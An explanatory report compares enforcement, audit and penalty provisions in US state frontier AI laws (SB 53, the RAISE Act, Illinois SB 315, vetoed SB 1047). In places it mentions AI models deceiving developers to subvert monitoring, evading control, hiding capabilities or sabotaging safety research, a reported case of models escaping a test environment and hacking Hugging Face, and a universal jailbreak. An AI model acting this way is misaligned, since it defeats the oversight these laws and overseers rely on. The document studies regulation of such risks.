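# Enforcement and Audit Provisions in US State Frontier AI Laws

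## What the state laws cover and how compliance can be checked

Frontier AI laws regulate the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the three share a template. A company must publish a document describing how it will keep its models from contributing to mass deaths or enormous property damage, follow that document, and report serious incidents to the state. If it doesn't, the state attorney general may sue for a financial penalty. Because every major developer has users in these states, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national framework.

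An attorney general can sue a company for breaking a commitment only if someone has noticed the breach. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who inspects the company and on whose behalf.

### Which companies and models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate (2026) text of the amended RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat these definitions almost word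 for word.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each release, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three statutes covers only large frontier developers, which are distinguished from smaller ones by revenue. If a company with $400 million in revenue conceals an incident, it breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty under that clause.

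A different weakness of the computing threshold is that it may miss models that advance the frontier. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10^26 operations and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections may prove too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the training done after the initial run, which the statutes also count, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

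A company that has trained even one model above the training compute threshold remains a frontier developer, but its framework, release reports and incident reports need to cover only its frontier models. A more efficient model below the threshold can be more capable than one above it and still fall outside all three laws.

From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law, but only the legislature can make the changes. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but an analysis from the California State Assembly lists that power among the provisions struck from the bill.

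New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges.

### Catastrophic risk, safety frameworks and incidents

All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the definition has two parts that must both be present. The first is scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is the model's part in that incident, which must take one of these forms:

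- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

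In a safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and limits these risks. The framework must address ten topics, including the capability thresholds that signal danger, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), internal governance, and the use of outside parties to assess risks. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

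Under any of these wordings, the developer decides most of what its framework requires. For instance, it must describe its approach to outside testing, but none of the three laws requires it to have any model tested by outsiders. Each law requires the developer to comply with the framework it has published, so a developer that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could violate.

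Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. All three laws define these incidents as the same four kinds of event. Three involve harm that has already happened: someone tampers with or steals model weights and death or bodily injury results, a catastrophic risk materializes, or developers lose control of a model and it causes death or injury. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

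The states differ on deadlines and recipients for incident reports. California requires developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, generally starting when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), and Illinois's go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. All three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

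The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 also use broader definitions. They cover dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer works on, regardless of how much computing power went into it, and they count a theft of model weights as an incident even if it damages only property. An employee may therefore have legal protection for reporting something that the company has no duty to report.

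### How the laws came about

- September 2024: California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that included annual audits and court orders.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, about a year after the veto by the reckoning of Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Morrison Foerster (2025) gave its effective date as January 1, 2026.
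- December 2025: New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after reaching an agreement with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill lacked "adequate specificity."
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signed the amendments, which brought the act close to California's text. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
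- July 6, 2026: Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 1, 2027. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

In early December 2026, then, SB 53 is the only one of the three in force.

### Five ways to check a company

All three laws rely chiefly on self-reporting. A large frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far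 as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

One safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another is reporting by employees. SB 53, for example, forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general.

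In an agency examination, the regulator's own staff inspect the company's records and question its people. Bank supervision is the familiar model. Examiners come on a schedule, whether or not anyone has accused the bank of anything, and the supervisor can privately demand corrections. Banks typically cover the cost through fees.

New York and Illinois both charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the law, but neither statute expressly authorizes on-site examinations of those developers. The omission is a little surprising in New York, where the legislature placed the new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which routinely examines banks and insurers.

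An independent audit also doesn't require an accusation, but the company hires the auditor. Only Illinois requires one, every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with the self-reported compliance of the earlier laws. An audit is different from outside testing of a model. An auditor examines whether the company kept its commitments, which may include bringing in an outside tester to find out what the model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with a pathogen.

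Periodic outside assessments under a settlement involve much the same work as an audit, but they arise after an authority has investigated a company and the company has agreed to terms. Those terms may be in a consent order, which is an agreement with an agency, or a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order. The Federal Trade Commission has long required such assessments in privacy and data security cases. The company hires an outside assessor, commonly every two years, to test a defined program against the order. Failing an assessment is riskier for the company than failing an audit, because the failure may be evidence that the company has broken the order as well as the underlying law.

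A monitor is an outside person or firm that watches a company's compliance after alleged wrongdoing and reports to an authority under a court order, an agency order or a settlement. Unlike an assessor, who measures compliance at intervals, a monitor usually stays for a fixed term with continuing access to staff and documents. Monitors often recommend changes that the company must adopt or argue against. The company pays the monitor, but it generally cannot choose the monitor on its own or dismiss one because it dislikes the findings. Orders use these labels inconsistently, so who picks the person and who reads the reports first are better guides to the role than the title.

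The table gives the usual arrangement for each method. Particular statutes and orders depart from it.

| Method | Who hires | Who pays | Who receives the report | What triggers it | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Nobody; the company uses its own staff | The company | The public, a state agency or both | A release, an incident or a statutory date | The attorney general may sue for a penalty |
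| Agency examination | The agency, using its own staff | The industry, through fees | The agency, usually in confidence | The agency's schedule or a specific concern | The agency demands corrections or opens an enforcement case |
| Independent audit | The company | The company | The company first; in Illinois, then the public and the state, with redactions | A statutory date | The auditor recommends fixes; the attorney general may sue over the violation |
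| Assessment under a settlement | The company, often with the authority's approval | The company | The authority, sometimes through the company | A settlement, then a fixed interval | The authority may treat the failure as a breach of the settlement |
| Monitor | The authority selects or approves | The company | The authority | Alleged wrongdoing, then an order or settlement | The authority may demand changes, extend the term or seek sanctions, including contempt if a court issued the order |

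### A hypothetical developer

A hypothetical case can be used to compare these methods and the laws behind them. A developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $200 million. In its published safety framework, it promises that an outside organization will test for catastrophic risk before each release. It skips the testing twice but publicly states that it has complied with the framework. No one is harmed.

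This developer's revenue is four times the threshold, so it counts as a large frontier developer in all three states. Its $200 million computing cost does not affect whether the enacted laws apply. The figure is included for comparison with SB 1047, under which the largest penalties would have depended on it. New York's original bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version adopted California's test.

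The developer broke its own framework twice and made a false statement about its compliance, but nothing in these facts amounts to a critical safety incident, so it has no incident to report. The good-faith exception might excuse the statement if the executive who made it had reasonable grounds to think the tests had taken place, though it would not excuse the missed tests. Only California's law could apply to releases in 2026, and the Illinois framework duty would not apply to any release before 2028.

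If each release involved a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer had to publish a transparency report disclosing how far outside evaluators took part. Anyone who compared an honest report with the developer's framework would see that the promised outside testing had not happened. If the developer misstated that as well, the people most likely to know would be its own safety staff and the testing organization that never received the model. An examiner or auditor could ask for the test results and discover that none existed, though an annual audit might come months after the release. An assessor or monitor arrives only after an authority has accused the company of something, but either could then check whether the developer tested its third release.

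## SB 1047: annual audits and court orders in the bill California vetoed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required the largest AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9, according to the bill history on the legislative tracking site LegiPlex. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

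As sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers regardless of revenue. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models that a company made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

The bill covered much the same harms as the later laws, but it set the threshold at mass casualties or, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a model, $500 million in damage. It also imposed broader duties. A developer had to write and follow a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. Even a developer that followed its framework could break the law by failing to take reasonable care to prevent these harms or by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially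 enabling one.

### The audit, step by step

From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor every year. The bill did not create a license for auditors or a list of approved firms. Auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" and any binding rules the state later issued.

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue audit rules by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. The first audits could have begun up to a year before rules existed on matters such as whether a firm could audit a developer it also advised. The rules could not take effect until a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models approved them. The board would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, as well as members of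 the AI industry and the open-source community.

The developer had to give the auditor whatever unredacted material the work required. The auditor then checked compliance with the bill's whole list of developer duties:

- before training: cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, and a written framework specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it
- before release: an assessment of whether the model could cause a critical harm, test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and safeguards
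- afterward: yearly reviews, incident reports to the attorney general within 72 hours, and a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior

The audit report had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. It also had to identify any violations and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signed the report to certify its results. This did not certify that the model was safe, but an auditor checking compliance with the ban on unreasonably risky releases could hardly avoid considering the model's safety.

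The bill required the developer to publish the report and send a copy to the attorney general. The developer could redact both versions only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. The attorney general could see the unredacted report on request, without filing a lawsuit, but the public could not obtain it through a records request. The developer had to keep the unredacted report while the model remained available and for five years afterward.

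In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to make auditing mandatory. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the amendments would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model commercially from 2028 without a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor. By August the certificate and accreditation requirements were gone. The final bill started audits two years sooner, but it did not require an audit before release and gave the auditor no power to delay one.

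### What the attorney general could have sought

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's main enforcement clause. It listed seven kinds of relief.

| Relief | Against whom | Limit | Harm or imminent threat needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty based on training compute | Developers | 10 percent of the compute cost for a first violation, 30 percent for a later one | Yes |
| Labor Code penalty | Developers and contractors that silence or punish whistleblowers | The amount in the Labor Code | No |
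| Smaller civil penalty | Auditors, and operators of large computing clusters | $50,000 for an operator's first violation, $100,000 for later violations, $10 million in total for related ones | No |
| Injunction or declaration | Any violator | The court's discretion | Not in the text |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Any violator | The loss, plus any punitive award | A loss, in practice |
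| Attorney's fees and costs | Any violator | The amount spent | No |
| "Any other relief that the court deems appropriate" | Any violator | The court's discretion | Not in the text |

The harm condition on the first penalty covered death, bodily harm, property damage and theft, as well as a violation that was itself "an imminent risk or threat to public safety." Because of this condition, a developer that never hired an auditor could not be fined unless harm or an imminent threat followed, even though an auditor who deliberately broke the audit rules could be fined when nobody was hurt. Otherwise, the most the attorney general could get against the developer was a court order to hire an auditor, and perhaps the cost of the lawsuit.

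### The August amendments

In the June draft, as the Assembly committee summarized it, the attorney general could seek the 10 and 30 percent penalties without showing harm, but injunctions, damages and shutdown orders required harm or an imminent risk. The penalties were also larger than in the final bill, because the percentages applied to the whole cost of developing the model apart from labor. The final bill required harm for the penalties but had no such condition in its clause on injunctions.

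Much of the pressure for the change came from AI companies. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning lawsuits over inadequate precautions when no disaster had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities, so a state agency writing standards might get them wrong. Anthropic preferred a system of deterrence in which developers would write their own frameworks and, if a catastrophe followed, a court could consider the framework's quality in deciding whether the developer was liable.

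The Assembly committee's analysis had already quoted the opposing view, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late." A penalty imposed after mass casualties can prevent the harm only if the company fears it enough beforehand.

Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. According to his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments limited the main penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, and removed explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model as court remedies. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar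 duty of reasonable care, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement.

Supporters and companies read the new injunction clause differently. Calvin said it brought the bill closer to existing California law, which allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the attorney general still had broad authority to enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm occurred, which the company called "a vector for overreach." Both readings are defensible, because the clause would have let the attorney general seek an order over any violation, but a judge would still have applied ordinary tests before granting one.

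The amendments also weakened the threat of a fine for companies that ignored their own frameworks, unexpectedly going further than Anthropic, a leading developer, had asked. Anthropic had been willing to keep enforcement before harm in three cases: failing to publish or implement a framework, making materially false statements about it, and creating an imminent catastrophic risk. Of these, the final bill allowed the compute-based penalty only for the third.

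### The hypothetical developer under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered the developer in the earlier hypothetical, which spent $200 million on computing, twice the bill's cost threshold. The developer promised outside testing before each release, skipped the testing twice and claimed to have complied.

Skipping the tests would have violated the duty to implement the framework as written. The false claim might have been a separate violation if it also broke another state law. A false statement of compliance to the attorney general would have been harder to excuse, because a senior officer had to sign it and describe how they had verified compliance.

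The maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation, which is 10 percent of $200 million, and $60 million for a later one. If each release had caused harm, and a court had treated the second as a subsequent violation, the two penalties could have totaled $80 million. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is 1 percent of that revenue.

But nobody was harmed, so the attorney general could have sought these penalties only by proving an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Skipping a test doesn't prove that, because the company still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous and has no results that might have shown an imminent threat. Without other evidence, such as an internal finding that the model gave useful help with a pathogen, the attorney general probably couldn't have won them.

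In principle, the attorney general could have sought an injunction requiring the company to complete the outside tests before a third release, correct its statement, or even suspend use of the two untested versions. To meet the standard that Calvin described, the state would have argued that the possible injury, a weapon or a major cyberattack, was irreparable even if its probability was uncertain. The developer would have answered that a missed test threatens nobody by itself. Its case would have been stronger against suspending a product than against an order to run tests it had already promised. SB 53 later took nearly the opposite approach, with a civil penalty for developers that break their own frameworks, even when no harm follows.

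The audit would have mattered most in this case, because the report would have had to list the missing tests as a violation. The company would have struggled to redact that finding as a trade secret. The attorney general could then have read the full report and gone to court already having evidence of the violation.

### Could the catch-all clause have supported a monitor?

A court could probably have appointed a monitor as an addition to an injunction. The bill did not mention monitors, and because it never became law, no court interpreted it. But it allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate," which is broad. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally, and the clause did not make relief conditional on harm. If a court had ordered the hypothetical developer to complete outside testing before each release, the judge could reasonably have wanted someone other than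 the company to confirm that it obeyed, because the company had already lied about such testing.

The developer could reasonably have objected that courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, which would have made a monitor harder to justify without an injunction to supervise. The legislature had also just removed shutdown and deletion from the listed remedies, and a defense lawyer would have called this a retreat from intrusive orders. But a monitor is much milder than deleting a model, and the legislature left the general clause in place.

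The annual audit could have helped either side. The company could have argued that it already had an outside inspector and did not need another. The state could have replied that the company chose and paid the auditor, who came once a year and could not make the company change anything. The state's argument would have been strongest if the company had also skipped an audit or misled its auditor.

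### The argument over mandatory audits

The case for audits began with the companies' incentives. The Assembly analysis opened with an open letter in which current and former AI company employees wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." Anthropic's August letter said that many developers already had detailed safety plans, but that lawmakers and the public had no way to verify that they followed them. Calvin added that an auditor could check whether a company was redacting its published documents appropriately, which an outside reader can't do.

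Opponents replied that auditors would have no settled standards to audit against. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for AI safety would make audits difficult for auditors and companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren said in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that the bill relied on federal and industry guidance that did not yet exist. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo (2024) still opposed the bill because standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped," though they welcomed its new public reporting requirements.

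The bill's defenders answered that developers would supply most of the standards themselves. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that each developer would design the details of its own framework and that the auditor would check compliance with it. This partly answers the objection, because an auditor needs no benchmark for AI safety to determine whether a promised test took place. But the audit covered every developer duty, including reasonable care, and the critics had a point there. Anthropic worried about the same provision. It wrote that the system could produce clear standards and a healthy auditing profession if done well, but that audits might miss the core safety questions if done badly. Overall, it judged that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

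The dispute over cost was partly about who would pay. Andreessen Horowitz called audits a heavy burden for startups and said that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. The Assembly committee thought the duties were not onerous, since they applied only to very expensive models and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Andreessen Horowitz also objected that the draft set no cost threshold for fine-tuned models. The August amendments added a $10 million threshold, which would have spared most companies that build on someone else's model, but not startups that trained a covered model of their own.

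A commentator quoted in DataIQ's *AI regulation SB 1047 is causing concerns in California* feared that annual audits would slow American developers and let rivals in less regulated places overtake them. That would have been a strong objection to the June draft, under which a late certificate would have delayed a model's release. It is weaker against the final bill, which would have let developers release a model while an audit was still under way.

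The legislature addressed the objection about confidentiality most directly. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that competitors could obtain proprietary information from audit reports through a public records request. The final bill exempted the reports from the state's public records law and allowed companies to redact trade secrets.

These changes did not end the opposition. In a coalition letter of August 23, the technology trade group CCIA (2024) said the amendments left most of the bill's core problems in place. Its main complaint was that a developer might be liable for harm from a model that someone else had built on the developer's own model.

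### The veto

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected to which models the bill covered and to the evidence behind the bill. He did not mention audits or injunctions. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable."

Newsom argued first that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by requiring the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. Kaplan's later disclosure about Claude models trained below the computing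 threshold strengthens the objection. Newsom signed SB 53 even though the same objection applies to it.

His second objection was that the bill did not account for how people would use a model. Its strict standards applied whether or not a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and they covered "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Supporters could answer that the bill addressed a different danger. A general-purpose chatbot may be harmless in nearly every setting and still help one user build a weapon, so the developer has to look for that ability before release, when nobody knows who the users will be.

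Third, Newsom wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance. This resembles the critics' complaint about missing audit standards, though he did not make that connection. He still wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended third-party assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed adding annual audits to SB 53, which would check only whether developers followed their own frameworks. It set the start date at 2030, four years later than in SB 1047, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow to meet the demand. The law Newsom signed did not include the audit requirement, and in August 2026 the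 software trade group BSA was still calling a California framework for independent AI verification premature.

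## SB 53: civil penalties for breaking one's own safety framework

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each violation, even if nobody is hurt. A developer can violate the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of doing so.

### The penalty clause

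The penalty clause is section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, enacted through the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It applies when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish, or to send to the state, a "compliant document" that the law requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
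- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

Because the documents must be "compliant", a developer violates the law if its framework skips one of the ten required topics or its transparency report leaves out the results of a risk assessment, even if it publishes on time. The developer may include the transparency report in a longer document, such as a system card (the safety and testing report that AI companies usually publish with a new model).

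The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation." The law sets no minimum and doesn't define severity. A judge would probably consider how dangerous the failure was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate. The penalty clause doesn't require proof that the developer knew it was breaking the law, so an honest mistake can bring a penalty, though probably a small one.

An earlier draft gave judges less discretion over penalties. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed tiers with fixed maximums. The maximum was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and $100,000 for a violation that either was knowing or created such a risk. For a violation that met both conditions, the maximum was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. Companies would also have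 had 30 days to fix a first violation in the lowest tier without a penalty.

The committee's September analysis lists the cut in the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, among the changes made to address opposition. The cut lowers the maximum for a company that repeatedly and knowingly creates danger. But for a deliberate violation that creates no material risk, the final law's maximum is ten times the July draft's.

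Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, not district attorneys, city attorneys, competitors or members of the public. Anyone can send the attorney general a complaint.

### A duty the company defines

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to keep the promises it chose to make, which turns formerly voluntary commitments into legal duties. The state also does not have to write technical standards, which quickly go out of date in this field.

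The drawback is that a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The attorney general can check whether a company kept a promise to have an outside organization test every model before release, but a company can hardly break a promise to consult outside experts where appropriate. Publishing the framework creates some pressure to promise more, because researchers, customers and rivals can see how little a company has promised, but it is unclear how strong that pressure is.

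A developer can also change its framework without the state's approval, and nothing in the law forbids a change that weakens it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate." After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer that wants to avoid a promised test can therefore drop the promise before releasing the model and announce the change afterward. For up to 30 days, outsiders would be checking the developer against an outdated document.

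Changing a framework after a release shouldn't excuse an earlier breach, because otherwise a company could erase any violation by rewriting its framework. SB 53 doesn't expressly address this question.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages those risks. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. It could apply to a blog post, an interview or a spokesperson's reply to a reporter, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires. A literally true statement can also mislead, for example if a company announces that outside experts tested its models when they tested only the older ones.

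The good-faith exception applies only if the speaker was sincere and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that the tests took place, but never asked anyone, may not meet the reasonableness requirement. The exception also does not protect an executive who has a convincing staff report but knows it is wrong, because the statement was not made in good faith.

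SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove that the exception applies. In whistleblower cases, by contrast, once an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly misunderstood its own framework may avoid a penalty for wrongly claiming compliance but still owe one for the breach.

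### What outsiders and the state learn

A large frontier developer must describe its approach to outside evaluation in its framework and summarize in each transparency report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

A developer can satisfy the transparency report requirement without naming the evaluators or publishing their findings separately. The July draft would have required it to disclose when the evaluators had access before release, how much access they had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could test or tell the public. Without those details, a reader can't easily tell a thorough outside test from a brief one.

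Some companies disclose more than the minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) names two government bodies that had early access to the model, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports that the British testers needed about 10 hours of manual work to find a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests.

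Developers send their incident reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. The attorney general, not the office, can sue for a penalty, but doesn't automatically receive either kind of document. The office may forward incident reports to other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The law has no such provision for the internal-use summaries, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The July draft would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general.

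Whistleblower reports go to the attorney general. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on those it has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both annual reports must be anonymized and aggregated, so the attorney general's may show that employees are raising concerns without revealing which company they work for. The attorney general doesn't have to report how many investigations it has opened or how many complaints it has received from outside groups.

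### What the law leaves out

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Under the Assembly committee's July 2025 proposal, auditors would have checked whether a developer had complied with its framework and identified any part too unclear for them to tell. They would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. These audits would have exposed frameworks that nobody can enforce, and nothing in the enacted law replaces them.

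The law doesn't provide for agency examinations either. No state office approves a framework before it takes effect or inspects the company afterward. The attorney general has general investigative powers under other California law, but SB 53 doesn't set up routine inspections without prior suspicion.

SB 53 does not expressly authorize injunctions to enforce the duties in its penalty clause, but it does authorize them in whistleblower cases. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A developer could argue that the legislature knew how to authorize injunctions and chose not to do so for safety frameworks. The state could answer that SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which leaves open whether another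 statute authorizes an injunction.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, but its models had since escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting.

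### The hypothetical developer under SB 53

The developer in the earlier hypothetical, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, twice released a model without the outside testing it had promised and then claimed to have complied. If both releases took place in 2026, the attorney general could seek penalties under SB 53 without the proof of harm or imminent threat that SB 1047 would have required.

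The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 doesn't define "violation." The last row of the table is for a slightly different case, in which the framework promised four separate outside tests for each model.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode as one violation | 1 | $1 million | 0.05% |
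| Each release without the promised testing | 2 | $2 million | 0.10% |
| Each release, plus the false claim of compliance | 3 | $3 million | 0.15% |
| The same, plus a deficient transparency report for each release | 5 | $5 million | 0.25% |
| Four missed tests for each release, plus the false claim | 9 | $9 million | 0.45% |

The developer would argue for one violation, because both omissions followed from a single decision not to use outside testers. The attorney general would answer that the promise applied to each release and that the developer broke it each time. Three is probably the most natural count. A count of five would require that the transparency reports also omitted or misdescribed the outside testing, and the developer would object that the state was penalizing it twice for the same conduct.

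These are maximums, and a court could award much less because nobody was hurt. The false claim would push the amount up, since it suggests the company knew about the missing tests. Even for nine violations, the company would pay less than 0.5% of a year's revenue. It would take 20 violations to match the $20 million that SB 1047 allowed for a first violation causing harm.

A penalty of this size is unlikely to outweigh the commercial value of releasing a major model a few weeks earlier. A company may worry more about the publicity and the chance that a court's finding will help plaintiffs in other lawsuits.

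### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can carry out long computing tasks. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy it revised in 2025. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

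According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk before it deploys such a model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these were protections against misalignment, in which the model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

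The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what triggers those protections. The Midas Project interpreted High cybersecurity capability as enough. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

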